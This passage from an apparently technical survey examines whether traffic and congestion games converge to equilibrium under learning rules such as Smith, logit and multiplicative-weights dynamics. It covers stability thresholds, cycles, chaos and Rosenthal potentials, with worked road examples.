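(2 − γ)(a² − ab + b²).

The second bracket is positive unless a and b are both zero. Costs are therefore strictly monotone when γ is below 2, and Smith dynamics converge from every starting state. When γ is exactly 2, costs are monotone but not strictly so, which is still enough for Smith dynamics to converge. Iryo and Watling do not rule out limit cycles below 2. Their conditions on the adjustment rule are looser, since switching rates may depend on the present shares in almost any way, and Hofbauer and Sandholm give a rule that can cycle even when costs are monotone.

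A queue at a bottleneck that lets cars through at a constant rate is exactly on this border. One extra car delays everyone behind it until the queue clears. On average, that is half the cars in its own slot and all the cars in the next, so the ratio is 2. This agrees with Mounce's result that constant capacity makes costs monotone but not strictly monotone. If capacity falls during the morning, the ratio rises above 2.

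A stable equilibrium of another kind can still exist when the ratio is above 2. Suppose group A's schedule cost for slot 1 is 3 instead of 1.75. Then u_A is never above −0.5, so group A settles in slot 2, and u_B becomes positive, so group B joins it there. This is the only equilibrium, and it is globally stable. In the original example, the schedule costs are small enough for delays to outweigh them, so each group keeps responding to the other.

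### The determinant, the trace and the index

Uniqueness restricts the sign of the determinant but not the trace. The restriction comes from a topological result about the index of a fixed point, which McLennan (2016) explains for economists in *The Index +1 Principle*. For an adjustment rule whose only rest points are the equilibria, the index of an equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of −J, where J is the matrix of slopes of the speeds at that point, provided the determinant is not zero. If none of these determinants is zero, the indices of all the equilibria add up to +1, so a unique equilibrium has index +1.

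With one population and two options, J is a single number, the slope of the speed. An index of +1 means that this slope is negative, so the state moves back toward the equilibrium from both sides. A unique equilibrium is therefore stable, as in the proof for two routes. The example with two bus lines has three equilibria. The two states in which everyone rides the same line each have index +1 and the even split has index −1, so the indices sum to +1.

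With two groups, the determinant of −J equals the determinant of J, which is the product of the two eigenvalues. If it is positive, the eigenvalues are both negative, both positive, or a complex conjugate pair. This rules out a saddle, which paths approach along one direction and leave along another, but not an equilibrium that repels in all directions. Stability also requires a negative trace, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. In higher dimensions, uniqueness restricts the eigenvalues even less. It requires only an even number of positive real eigenvalues and does not limit the number of complex pairs with positive real parts.

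In *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000) showed that a connected set of equilibria can be asymptotically stable under some rule in a broad class of adjustment rules only if its index equals its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape. A single point has Euler characteristic +1, so an isolated equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every rule in the class, and a forecaster can discard it without knowing which of these rules people follow. But a unique equilibrium always has index +1, so the theorem never rules it out. McLennan argues that economists should treat index +1 as a basic requirement for any equilibrium they expect to observe, and notes that some equilibria that meet it are evidently unstable.

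### Nine cases

Iryo and Watling classified all games with two groups and two options in which the sign of each interaction is the same in every state and the determinant is never zero. The four interactions are the effects of each group on itself and on the other group. An effect is attracting if more users on an option make it more appealing, and crowding if they make it less appealing. Swapping the names of the groups, or of one group's options, gives an equivalent game, so the 24 combinations reduce to nine. In the table, "mixed" means an equilibrium at which both groups use both options.

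| Case | Interactions | Example | Determinant, trace | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all attracting, stronger within groups | two communities in one city that copy travel habits | +, + | everyone on the same option; sometimes also each group on its own |
| 2 | all crowding, stronger within groups | route choice with one type of vehicle | +, − | the mixed one, if it exists |
| 3 | all attracting, stronger between groups | communities in two cities, with congestion inside each | − | everyone on the same option |
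| 4 | all crowding, stronger between groups | cars and bicycles that get in each other's way | − | the groups on different options |
| 5 | A attracts both groups, B crowds both; stronger within groups | shared rides, with A offering seats and B taking them | − | all of A on one option |
| 6 | as in case 5, but stronger between groups | followers who imitate leaders and add congestion | +, either | may be none |
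| 7 | A attracts itself; the other effects are crowding | a new car-sharing service that only A uses | − | all of A on one option |
| 8 | each group attracts itself; effects between groups have opposite signs | the bottleneck with a ratio above 2 | +, + | may be none |
| 9 | each group crowds itself; effects between groups have opposite signs | the bottleneck with a ratio below 2 | +, − | the mixed one, if it exists |

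If the determinant is negative, a mixed equilibrium is a saddle with index −1, so there must be other equilibria. If all interactions are attracting, everyone choosing the same option is also an equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium can therefore be both unique and unstable only in cases 6 and 8, which according to Iryo and Watling are the two cases that may have no stable equilibrium.

With leaders and followers, stability depends on how fast each group adjusts relative to the other. Suppose the interaction matrix has rows (0.5, −1) for leaders and (2, −1) for followers, and the only equilibrium is an even split of both groups. The determinant is 1.5. If both groups respond equally fast to a saving, the trace is proportional to 0.5 − 1, which is negative, so the equilibrium is stable. If leaders respond three times as fast as followers, the trace is proportional to 1.5 − 1, which is positive,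 so the equilibrium repels. Changing the speeds multiplies each row by a positive number, which never changes the sign of the determinant and can change the sign of the trace only when the two diagonal entries have opposite signs. In the bottleneck example both diagonal entries are positive, so the equilibrium is unstable at any speeds.

### Why eigenvalues are not enough

The calculation for the bottleneck relied on an even split. Under Smith dynamics, the number of users who leave an option is proportional to the number on it, so the speed of adjustment usually has a kink at equilibrium, with a different slope on each side. In the thirty-car example, five cars take the direct road and 25 take the bypass at equilibrium. Five drivers have a reason to leave the direct road if it is a minute slower, compared with 25 if the bypass is a minute slower, so traffic returns to equilibrium five times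 as fast in the second case.

In one dimension the kink is harmless because adjustment on either side leads back to the equilibrium. With two groups, there are four regions around the equilibrium, depending on which option is better for each group. Each region has its own matrix, so an ordinary eigenvalue test, which uses a single matrix, does not apply. Iryo and Watling trace the kink to the reasonable assumption that users switch to better options and never to worse ones, which also ensures that every equilibrium is a rest point. They cite a textbook on such systems that calls a general classification "hopeless".

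The paper avoids the problem in a plane by measuring areas. A path that makes one full turn around the equilibrium can be closed into a loop with a short piece of the line on which one group is indifferent. No state crosses the path itself, so if areas inside the loop expand as the states move, states must be leaving through the short piece, and the path has ended further out than it began. Close to the equilibrium, areas expand in all four regions if each group attracts itself, and shrink in all four if each group crowds itself. The argument works only when the state is a point in a plane, so the paper considers only two groups with two options.

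### Drivers with different cost functions

In ordinary road traffic, groups of drivers value time differently, pay different tolls or know different roads. When two types of vehicle choose between the same two routes and delays rise strictly with traffic, the game falls under case 2 or case 4 of Iryo and Watling's classification. In both cases, a mixed equilibrium is stable if it is the only equilibrium. Larger networks need other methods, and the equilibrium there may not even be unique.

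Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, identified the networks in which each user's equilibrium cost is unique, whatever the users' cost functions. He assumed a single origin and a single destination, and costs that rise strictly with the traffic on each link and may differ between users. Under these assumptions, the networks are those he calls nearly parallel and chains of them. A nearly parallel network is a single route, or two separate routes, or two separate routes with one or more extra paths that all join the same two points. Examples include any number of separate routes, and two routes with a cross-link between them. In every other network, some cost functions produce several equilibria with different costs.

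The sixty-driver network, with two links from A to B and two from B to C, is a chain of two parallel networks, so it has the uniqueness guarantee. Adding a direct road from A to C removes that guarantee. Milchtaich's example for the enlarged network has three classes of users, each choosing between the direct road and one route through B. In one equilibrium, the largest class takes the direct road and every user's cost is 18/7. In another, the largest class goes through B, the other two take the direct road, and every user's cost is 24/7, a third higher.

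The differences between users have to affect how steeply costs rise with traffic. Milchtaich's paper shows that equilibrium flows on the links are unique in any network if users' costs for each link differ only by constants, as they do when a fixed toll bothers some people more than others. With several origins and destinations, the conditions are stricter. *The Uniqueness Property for Networks with Several Origin-Destination Pairs* (Meunier and Pradeau, 2012) shows that on ring roads, where each driver can go round either way, flows are unique for all cost functions only if no stretch of road, taken in one direction, belongs to more than two routes.

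### Logit dynamics on parallel routes

These theorems do not establish whether drivers reach the equilibrium. Cianfanelli and Como (2019), in *On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games*, studied this question for logit dynamics, in which a driver who reconsiders chooses route r with probability proportional to exp(−Cᵣ/η), where Cᵣ is the route's cost to that driver and η is the noise level. Drivers choose almost at random when η is large and nearly always choose their lowest-cost route when it is small.

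Their theorem covers networks of separate parallel routes and chains of such networks. For any number of groups and any delay functions that do not fall as traffic grows, logit dynamics converge from every starting state to a single state. As the noise vanishes, this state approaches the set of user equilibria.

The proof starts with the total traffic on each route, regardless of group. On parallel routes, the delay on a route depends only on the total traffic there, so future totals depend only on current totals. If two copies of the system differ only in that one has a little more traffic on route s, the extra traffic makes s no more attractive to anybody. The flow of drivers choosing s therefore does not rise, and the flow choosing any other route does not fall. Since any flow s loses goes to the other routes, the difference between the two copies, added up over the routes, shrinks at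 least as fast as e⁻ᵗ. The totals converge, and once they stop changing, each group settles as well. In a chain, the probability of a route is a product with one factor for each stage, so each stage converges on its own.

When two groups use two parallel roads, the rows of the interaction matrix are (−s_A, −s_A) and (−s_B, −s_B), where s_A and s_B are the rates at which each group's cost difference responds to total traffic. If s_A and s_B differ, the costs are not monotone and there is no potential, so the earlier proofs do not apply. The trace is still negative, so total traffic cannot spiral outward. The determinant is zero, so there may be a line of equilibria with the same total traffic. In one of Cianfanelli and Como's examples, both roads cost 2 to both groups when each road carries one unit of traffic, however the groups divide between them. In their simulation, logit dynamics settled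 near the state in which each group splits evenly.

Their theorem does not cover the nearly parallel networks in Milchtaich's uniqueness theorem whose routes overlap. In these networks, more traffic on one route slows any other route that shares a link with it, and the comparison of the two copies fails. It also fails with several origins and destinations, even if the routes are parallel. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, extended the result to traffic in which some vehicles add more congestion than others, again on chains of parallel routes, but described stability with different cost functions as largely open. So in some networks the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique, but nobody has proved that it attracts.

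### How noise changes the answer

In *Stability and bifurcations in transportation networks with heterogeneous users*, Cianfanelli, Como and Toso (2022) studied networks of any shape. An equilibrium is strict if each group uses a single route that is strictly better for it than any other. The paper proves that logit dynamics have a stable state close to every strict equilibrium when noise is low enough, and exactly one steady state, which is globally stable, when noise is high enough.

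They illustrate the change with three groups in a network where two roads leave the origin and each forks before the destination. Of the game's three user equilibria, two are strict, and in the third every group splits between two routes. In simulations with a noise level above about 0.31, traffic converged to the same state from different starts. Below that level, this state became unstable and two stable states appeared. As the noise fell further, the stable states moved toward the strict equilibria and the unstable one moved toward the third. This matches the index rule, because two stable equilibria with index +1 require a third with index −1.

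High noise also stabilises the bottleneck example with the ratio of 2.5. At the even split, each group is indifferent between its slots, so logit drivers also divide evenly and the state is a rest point at every noise level η. Near it, logit dynamics have the slope matrix M/(4η) − I, where M is the interaction matrix and I the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues have real part 0.5/(4η) − 1, which is negative when η is above 1/8. At η = 1/8, a commuter who sees a difference of 1/8 between two slots, about 6% of the equilibrium delay in slot 2, picks the better one 73% of the time. If commuters choose more accurately than this, the equilibrium repels. Above η = 1/2, an argument like the one for parallel routes proves convergence from every start. The stable state is an exact user equilibrium only because both groups split evenly there. With other schedule costs, noise strong enough to stop the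 cycling would generally also make traffic settle away from the user equilibrium.

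## Two routes and a fixed learning rate: overshooting, cycles and chaos

In the three-slot bottleneck, traffic moves away from the equilibrium because two groups of commuters react to each other. A single group choosing between two roads always reaches a unique equilibrium if it adjusts continuously, but it can overshoot if it adjusts once a day. Horowitz showed in 1984 that on two links with a unique equilibrium, traffic may converge to it, oscillate around it forever or settle somewhere else, depending on how drivers use past travel times to choose a route.

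The clearest results concern the multiplicative weights rule with a fixed learning rate. Li and colleagues proved that this rule converges if the learning rate is small enough, and for two roads we can calculate exactly how small.

### Tomorrow's traffic in one formula

Suppose N drivers choose between two roads, and a share x of them takes road 1. Each driver adds k₁ minutes to road 1 or k₂ minutes to road 2, so the travel times are

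c₁ = k₁Nx and c₂ = k₂N(1 − x).

The route costs c₁ and c₂ are equal when x = b = k₂/(k₁ + k₂), which is the only user equilibrium. The gap c₁ − c₂ is (k₁ + k₂)N(x − b).

Each evening, drivers learn both travel times, and the weight of each road shrinks by a factor exp(−λ × travel time), where λ is the learning rate. Tomorrow's share x' on road 1 is that road's part of the total weight:

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))), with a = λ(k₁ + k₂)N.

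The number a is the learning rate multiplied by the change in the gap, in minutes, if all drivers move from one road to the other, so it rises with both demand and the learning rate.

The rule is simpler when written for the odds of taking road 1, x/(1 − x). Each day the odds change by a factor exp(−a(x − b)). If L is the logarithm of the odds, then

L' = L − a(x − b).

Near the equilibrium, a small displacement u of the share changes L by u/(b(1 − b)). Substituting this on both sides gives

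u' = (1 − ab(1 − b)) u.

The factor in front of u is the slope of the map at b. If a is below 1/(b(1 − b)), the slope is positive and traffic approaches the equilibrium from one side. Between that value and twice that value, traffic overshoots each day, but by less than the day before. Above

a = 2/(b(1 − b))

each overshoot is larger than the last, and the equilibrium repels. The threshold is 8 for an even split and higher for any other split. At or below the threshold, traffic converges from every start at which both roads carry some drivers, as Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*. An empty road stays empty under this rule.

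The formula also applies to the thirty cars. If x is the share of cars on the direct road, that road is 30(x − 1/6) minutes slower than the bypass, so b = 1/6 and a = 30λ. The equilibrium repels if a exceeds 14.4, or equivalently if λ exceeds 0.48, which means that one extra minute on a road cuts the odds of choosing it by more than about 38%.

### Two identical roads

With two identical roads, b is 0.5. The table shows the percentage of drivers on road 1 over time, starting at 60%, for one value of a below the threshold of 8 and one above it.

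| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 6 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| a = 10 | 60.0 | 35.6 | 70.0 | 24.0 | 81.0 | 16.1 | 85.1 | 14.6 |

At a = 6 the slope is −0.5, so each error is about half the size of the previous one. At a = 10 the slope is −1.5, and the swings grow until the share of drivers on road 1 alternates daily between 85.5% and 14.5%.

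Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, proved that traffic on identical roads never does anything more complicated than settle into a two-day cycle. Once a exceeds 8, this cycle attracts every starting share except a countable set from which traffic eventually lands exactly on 50%. As a grows, the two points of the cycle move toward 0 and 1. At a = 20, about 99.3% of drivers take the same road on any given day.

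This game has a potential function, and its only minimum is the equilibrium. Beckmann's potential for the two roads is

B = ½(k₁ + k₂)N² × [(x − b)² + b(1 − b)],

so it depends only on how far the share is from b. A day's adjustment lowers B if it leaves traffic closer to b than before, on either side. In the second row of the table it never does: B rises every day, although every day drivers on balance move to the road that was faster. The earlier formula, by which a selfish switch lowers the potential by the time saved, holds for a small amount of traffic. When a third of the drivers move at once, the road they join slows down as they arrive, and the last of them lose more than the first ones gain.

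### Chaos when the roads differ

If b is not 0.5, raising a can take traffic past a two-day cycle and into chaos. In a simulation by Chotibut and colleagues with b = 0.7, traffic converged when a was small. As they raised a, it settled into a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and finally became chaotic. They proved that every uneven split leads to chaos when a is large enough.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, by Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), contains a short proof. Adding up the formula for L over three days gives

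L₃ = L₀ − a(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − 3b).

The share on day 3 is therefore lower than on day 0 whenever the first three shares add up to more than 3b. If b is below 0.5, we can choose a positive starting share x₀ between 3b − 1 and b. Because x₀ is below b, road 1 is faster, and if a is large enough nearly everyone takes it on day 1. Then x₀ + x₁ is already more than 3b, so x₃ < x₀ < x₁. By a known theorem, a continuous map of an interval with such a path has a cycle of exactly three days. For b above 0.5, the same argument works with the roads exchanged. For b = 0.5 the argument fails, because 3b − 1 equals b and no x₀ lies between them.

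Oleksandr Sharkovsky proved that a continuous map of an interval with a three-day cycle also has cycles of every length. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that such a map also has an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close and moving apart again. Mathematicians call this Li–Yorke chaos.

An earlier paper, *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, by Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), includes an example that reduces to the map with b = 0.75 and a = 24, where the threshold is about 10.7. A starting share of 40% becomes 24% after three days, while a starting share of 50% becomes 99.7%. Since the share falls in the first case and rises in the second, by continuity some starting share between 40% and 50% returns to exactly its initial value after three days.

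Li–Yorke chaos means that irregular paths exist, but they can be rare. At some values of a, a cycle may attract paths from almost every starting point even though the map is chaotic in this sense. Chotibut and colleagues show that the map never has more than two attracting cycles, and that attracting cycles of various lengths appear and vanish as demand changes. For a forecaster, the difference between cycles and chaos matters less than it might seem, because above the threshold almost no path reaches the equilibrium in either case.

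Palaiopanos and colleagues studied two players instead of a crowd. Each player chooses road 1 with some probability, and the map describes how that probability changes. Their other example is the map with b = 0.5 and a = 10, as in the second row of the table. The two-player version is weaker evidence about unique equilibria because both examples also have equilibria in which the players take different roads, and because the map applies only if both players start with the same probability. With a continuum of drivers, the equilibrium is unique and the share x describes the whole state, so the chaotic map applies from every starting share.

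### Correct averages, higher costs

Even when traffic never settles, its average is right. Over n days, the formula for L adds up to

Lₙ = L₀ − a × (sum of the daily differences x − b).

L stays within fixed bounds because a road with nearly all the drivers is slow and loses drivers the next day. The sum is therefore bounded too, and dividing it by n gives a value that shrinks to zero as n grows. So the average share converges to b for any a, from every start with both roads in use. This result depends on the learning rule, and the fluctuations in the nine-day cycle of the thirty cars do not average out to the equilibrium.

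The gap in travel times must average out over time, but this guarantees that the average share of traffic equals the equilibrium share only if travel times increase linearly with traffic. Chotibut and colleagues extend their proof of chaos to travel times that are polynomial functions of traffic. With such travel times, neither road is noticeably faster on average, but the average share need not equal the equilibrium share. Planners commonly use travel-time curves that bend upward, so average traffic could differ from the equilibrium forecast even in this model.

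Drivers pay for the fluctuations even when the averages are exact. The average total travel time, relative to its value at equilibrium, is

1 + (average of (x − b)²) / (b(1 − b)).

In the two-day cycle at a = 10, the average total is 50% above the equilibrium level. At a = 20 it is 97% above, and as a grows further it approaches twice the equilibrium level, the worst possible for identical roads. The loss rises steeply just above the threshold, where raising a from 8 to 8.1 adds almost 4%.

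Each road's travel time, averaged over days, is still the same as at equilibrium. The loss arises because more drivers use a road on the days when it is slow. In the cycle at a = 10, a driver who took road 1 every day would spend a third less time travelling than the average driver.

These results complicate the use of a standard measure, the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In this model the equilibrium also minimizes total travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1. Chotibut and colleagues conclude that the measure can be too optimistic about drivers who keep adjusting. It can also be too pessimistic, because it may be based on an equilibrium that adjusting players leave. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) found that the worst equilibria, the ones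 that make the known bounds tight, are unstable. In some standard congestion games, these equilibria have the highest potential, and adjusting players move away from them wherever else they start. Players in such an equilibrium use options that are strictly worse than an alternative in almost every other state. Those games also have better equilibria, since the state with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium.

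### Other ways of learning from accumulated costs

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family that computer scientists call "follow the regularized leader". Each day, the population picks the share x that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the learning rate times the total cost that this share would have had over all past days. The second is a penalty r(x), the regularizer, which discourages extreme shares. The resulting rule is

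r'(x') = r'(x) − a(x − b),

where r' on both sides is the slope of the penalty. If the penalty is the negative of the entropy of the shares, its slope is the logarithm of the odds, and the rule is multiplicative weights.

Bielawski and colleagues studied all smooth, symmetric, convex penalties that are steep enough to keep both roads in use. The equilibrium is stable if a is below twice the penalty's curvature at b and repelling if a is above that value, so a more strongly curved penalty keeps it stable at higher demand. For an even split, the threshold is 16 with the logarithmic barrier, −ln x − ln(1 − x), and 8 with multiplicative weights. For the split in the thirty-car example, the thresholds are about 75 and 14.4.

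No penalty in this class removes the instability. With any of them, every uneven split leads to chaos when a is large enough, by the same three-day argument as above. The time averages also equal the equilibrium share in every case.

One of their examples shows that local stability does not guarantee convergence from every starting point. They built a penalty from the entropy and an additional logarithmic term, with b = 0.61 and a = 3.25. Because a is below the stability threshold of about 3.28, traffic returns to the equilibrium after a small perturbation. But they proved that the same map has a six-day cycle and Li–Yorke chaos. In their simulations, some starting points led to the equilibrium, and others led to either an attracting cycle or chaos, depending on a.

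Bielawski and colleagues proved that, for the usual penalties, including the entropy and the logarithmic barrier, a locally stable equilibrium is also globally stable. An exception with a specially shaped penalty shows that local stability does not guarantee global stability for every rule in this family.

### Three daily versions of replicator dynamics

As the daily steps of multiplicative weights shrink, the rule approaches replicator dynamics. Several other daily rules do too, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three of them in a game where each player does better on the less crowded of two options. Let p be the equilibrium share and δ the step size, scaled to play the same role as a.

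| Daily rule | How shares change | Slope at equilibrium | As the step grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | each option grows by a factor 1 + δ × payoff, then shares are rescaled | 1/(1 + δp(1 − p)) | converges at any step size |
| Imitation | a user compares with a random other user and copies a better option, with probability proportional to the gain | 1 − δp(1 − p) | depends on the split |
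| Exponential weights | each option's weight is multiplied by exp(δ × payoff) | 1 − δp(1 − p) | two-day cycle for an even split, chaos for every other |

The first rule models biological reproduction. Its slope is always between 0 and 1, so traffic near the equilibrium never overshoots. When δ is large, the growth factors depend almost entirely on the ratio of the two payoffs, which limits how strongly users can react.

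Imitation has the same threshold as exponential weights, 2/(p(1 − p)), but its step size δ has an upper limit, above which the rule would produce shares below 0 or above 1. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the threshold lies beyond this limit, so imitation always converges. The thirty cars, with p = 1/6, fall in this range. Imitation becomes chaotic at large steps when p is between about 0.44 and 0.56. This includes the even split, which is the only case without chaos for exponential weights. At p = 0.45 both rules lose stability at a step of about 8.1, but the cycle doubles again at about 10.5 under imitation and only at about 25 under exponential weights.

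Palaiopanos and colleagues had already found a similar contrast between two forms of multiplicative weights. The linear form multiplies each weight by 1 − ε × cost, and the exponential form multiplies it by (1 − ε) to the power of the cost. They proved that under the linear form, the expected potential falls every day in every congestion game with finitely many players, even if players learn at different rates. In the two examples where the exponential form cycles or becomes chaotic, the linear form converges with the same ε.

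However, the same ε can give a much higher learning rate in the exponential form than in the linear form. The linear form requires ε times the highest possible cost to be below 1, so that weights stay positive. The first example uses ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is just under that limit for costs of up to 1. In the exponential form, this ε corresponds to a learning rate λ of 10, ten times the limit. If λ had to obey the same limit, a would be below 2 on any two roads with costs proportional to traffic, and the equilibrium would be stable. Much of the linear form's advantage thus comes from a cap on the learning rate that tightens as costs rise.

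### Forgetting the past

Multiplicative weights gives a travel time from last year as much influence as yesterday's. In *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022) let drivers forget a fraction σ of their accumulated experience each day. The rule becomes

L' = (1 − σ)L − a(x − b).

With σ = 0, the learning rule is multiplicative weights. With σ = 1, drivers respond only to yesterday's travel times and choose routes with probabilities given by the logit formula.

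Forgetting changes where traffic settles. At rest, σL = −a(x − b), so the share lies between b and one half and equals b only if b is one half. In the thirty-car example, with a learning rate of 0.2 and σ = 0.5, traffic settles with about 7.7 cars on the direct road instead of five, and that road is 2.7 minutes slower than the bypass. The drivers do not correct the difference because forgetting offsets what they learn from it.

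Forgetting makes the rest point unstable at a lower value of a. For an even split, the threshold is 4(2 − σ), which falls from 8 without forgetting (σ = 0) to 4 when drivers remember only yesterday (σ = 1). In the first row of the earlier table, where a = 6, traffic would stop converging if drivers forgot more than half of their experience each day. Bielawski and colleagues proved that, for every split, the threshold falls as σ rises. They also found that with any forgetting, a large enough value of a makes every split unstable, whereas without forgetting, a sufficiently uneven split is stable for any given a.

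When the system is unstable, forgetting can replace chaos with a regular cycle, but it cannot restore convergence. For large a, traffic ends in a two-day cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and becomes chaotic if b lies outside that range. With b = 0.4, for example, a large a leads to chaos when σ is 0 or 0.25, and to a two-day cycle when σ is 0.5.

The result depends on drivers adding up past costs. Suppose instead that they keep a running average, in which yesterday has weight σ and the previous average has weight 1 − σ. The rule is then

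L' = (1 − σ)L − σA(x − b),

where A measures how strongly drivers respond to the average. For an even split, the rest point is stable if A is below 4(2 − σ)/σ. This is 4 when only yesterday counts and 76 when yesterday has a weight of one tenth, so a longer memory helps considerably. It also leaves the rest point where it was, since σ cancels from the condition for rest. That point is still not the user equilibrium unless the split is even, because drivers who respond to an average with finite strength never equalize the travel times exactly. For drivers of this kind, the suggestion by Beckmann and his co-authors about older experience is therefore sound.

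### Does higher demand really destabilize traffic?

Chotibut and colleagues interpret the threshold as a carrying capacity, the level of demand above which traffic no longer converges for a fixed learning rate and two given roads. This conclusion depends on not rescaling costs. Researchers in theoretical computer science commonly rescale them so that the highest possible cost is always 1, in which case a would not grow with demand.

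They defend the choice by pointing out that delays get longer as demand grows, and that drivers should react more strongly to longer delays. They argue that rescaling only hides the problem, because it measures time in units of the worst possible traffic jam. The 2022 paper by Bielawski and colleagues adds that experiments on other games often find strong responses to payoffs. Those estimates do not show how commuters react to minutes of delay.

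The effect of demand on stability depends on whether drivers respond to the absolute or the relative gap in travel time between the roads. Suppose they respond to the gap as a fraction of the equilibrium travel time, with strength h. The equilibrium travel time is proportional to demand, so demand cancels. The slope at equilibrium is then 1 − h for any demand and any split, and the equilibrium is stable if h is below 2. Traffic therefore converges at any level of demand unless a 1% difference in travel time changes the odds of choosing a road by more than about 2%.

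The roads matter too. Chotibut and colleagues assume that both roads slow down with traffic. In the thirty-car example the bypass never does, so any additional cars take it and the direct road still carries five at equilibrium. With N cars, the condition for stability is

λ < 0.4 / (1 − 5/N).

The limit on the learning rate is 0.48 for thirty cars and approaches 0.4 as N grows. Drivers with a learning rate of 0.45 would converge with up to 45 cars but not with more. Drivers with a rate of 0.3 would converge at any demand, even if they respond to minutes. An uncongested alternative can therefore prevent the instability altogether.

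### Smaller steps and fresher information

If demand stays the same and the learning rate shrinks over time, a eventually falls below the threshold. Li and colleagues' theorem then covers this game, provided the steps do not shrink too fast. Chotibut and colleagues agree that shrinking steps work in the long run, but object that the wait can be very long. For example, if a is 1,000/√n on day n and the two roads are identical, a takes about 15,600 days, or 43 years, to fall below the threshold of 8.

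Growing demand can also cancel the effect of a shrinking learning rate. If the rate shrinks like 1/√n, demand that grows like √n keeps *a* constant, and traffic can remain chaotic forever. Chotibut and colleagues also doubt that people learn with shrinking steps, since a driver with a tiny step has practically stopped learning. That objection is weaker for an algorithm that routes data, because its designer can choose the step.

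A third remedy is to shorten the delay in the information. Imagine drivers who adjust continuously by replicator dynamics but see travel times on a board that changes only once every T hours. Between two updates they keep reacting to the same gap, even after it has closed. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes at a constant rate, and over one interval it changes by −λTG(x − b), where λ is now a learning rate per hour, x is the share at the last update and G is the change in the gap when all drivers switch roads. This is exactly the multiplicative weights map, with a = λTG. Traffic converges if

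T ≤ 2/(λG b(1 − b)).

In the thirty-car example, G is 30 minutes. If a one-minute gap shifts the odds by about 10% an hour, then λ is 0.1 and the board must update at least every 4.8 hours. If drivers react ten times as fast, it must update about every 29 minutes. The instability depends on how far drivers move before they see the result, so slower reactions and faster updates work equally well against it.

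## A finite number of players: routing, split traffic and job scheduling

A finite number of players can avoid overshooting by moving one at a time. In the games Rosenthal defined in 1973, this always leads them to an equilibrium.

### Rosenthal's potential

Suppose nᵣ players use resource r and each of them pays cᵣ(nᵣ). Rosenthal's potential is

P = Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ)],

which is Beckmann's potential with sums in place of integrals. When one player moves from r to s, P loses the term cᵣ(nᵣ), which is what the player was paying, and gains cₛ(nₛ + 1), which is what the player now pays. P changes by exactly the change in that player's cost, and the same holds if players choose routes made of several links.

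If every move leaves the mover better off, P falls each time and no state can recur. The number of states is finite, so the moves must end, and they end only where nobody gains by moving alone. Such a state is a pure equilibrium, in which each player picks one option with certainty. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who developed the general theory of potential games in 1996, used the name "finite improvement property" for the fact that such moves must end.

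The argument also holds when the equilibrium isn't unique. With thirty whole cars and y of them on the direct road, P is 1500 − 5y + y(y + 1)/2. Its lowest value is 1490, at both y = 4 and y = 5, which are the two equilibrium splits. If all the cars start on the direct road, they leave one by one until five remain, and if all start on the bypass, four move to the direct road.

The moves have to happen one at a time. Suppose two drivers choose between two identical links, on each of which the travel time in minutes equals the number of users. If both drivers are on link 1, each spends two minutes and expects to spend one on link 2. If both switch, they meet again on link 2, and this can repeat forever. The game has three equilibria, two in which the drivers use different links and a mixed one in which each chooses a link by tossing a coin. Randomness ends the cycle. If each driver who could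 gain switches with probability one half each day, the two end up on different links after two days on average.

### Drivers with their own cost functions

The potential exists because everybody using a resource has the same cost. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, let each player have their own cost function for each resource, rising with the number of users, and choose a single resource. He proved that such a game always has a pure equilibrium. With two resources, every sequence of improving moves ends. With two players, it ends if each move is a best reply, meaning the best option available at that moment. With three players and three resources, even best replies can cycle.

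In his example, with payoffs converted here to minutes, each driver has a favourite route that takes 11 minutes alone and 17 when shared, and a fallback that takes 13 minutes alone and 16 when shared. The remaining route takes 75 minutes, so the driver never uses it. The favourite and fallback are routes 3 and 2 for driver 1, routes 1 and 3 for driver 2, and routes 2 and 1 for driver 3. The table shows the cycle, with travel times in minutes.

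| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| route 2, 13 | route 1, 17 | route 1, 16 | driver 1 to route 3, which takes 11 |
| route 3, 11 | route 1, 17 | route 1, 16 | driver 2 to route 3, which takes 16 |
| route 3, 17 | route 3, 16 | route 1, 13 | driver 3 to route 2, which takes 11 |
| route 3, 17 | route 3, 16 | route 2, 11 | driver 1 to route 2, which takes 16 |
| route 2, 16 | route 3, 13 | route 2, 17 | driver 2 to route 1, which takes 11 |
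| route 2, 16 | route 1, 11 | route 2, 17 | driver 3 to route 1, which takes 16 |

The last move restores the first row. The game has two pure equilibria, one with every driver alone on their favourite route and the other with every driver alone on their fallback. It is therefore not an example of a unique equilibrium that fails to attract.

The cycle is also easily broken. In each row of the table, two drivers could gain by moving. The cycle continues if the listed driver moves, but a move by the other leads straight to an equilibrium. If each is equally likely to move, the chance that the cycle lasts ten moves is less than one in a thousand. Milchtaich proved that in every game of this kind, players who move in random order reach an equilibrium with probability one, because some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium from any state.

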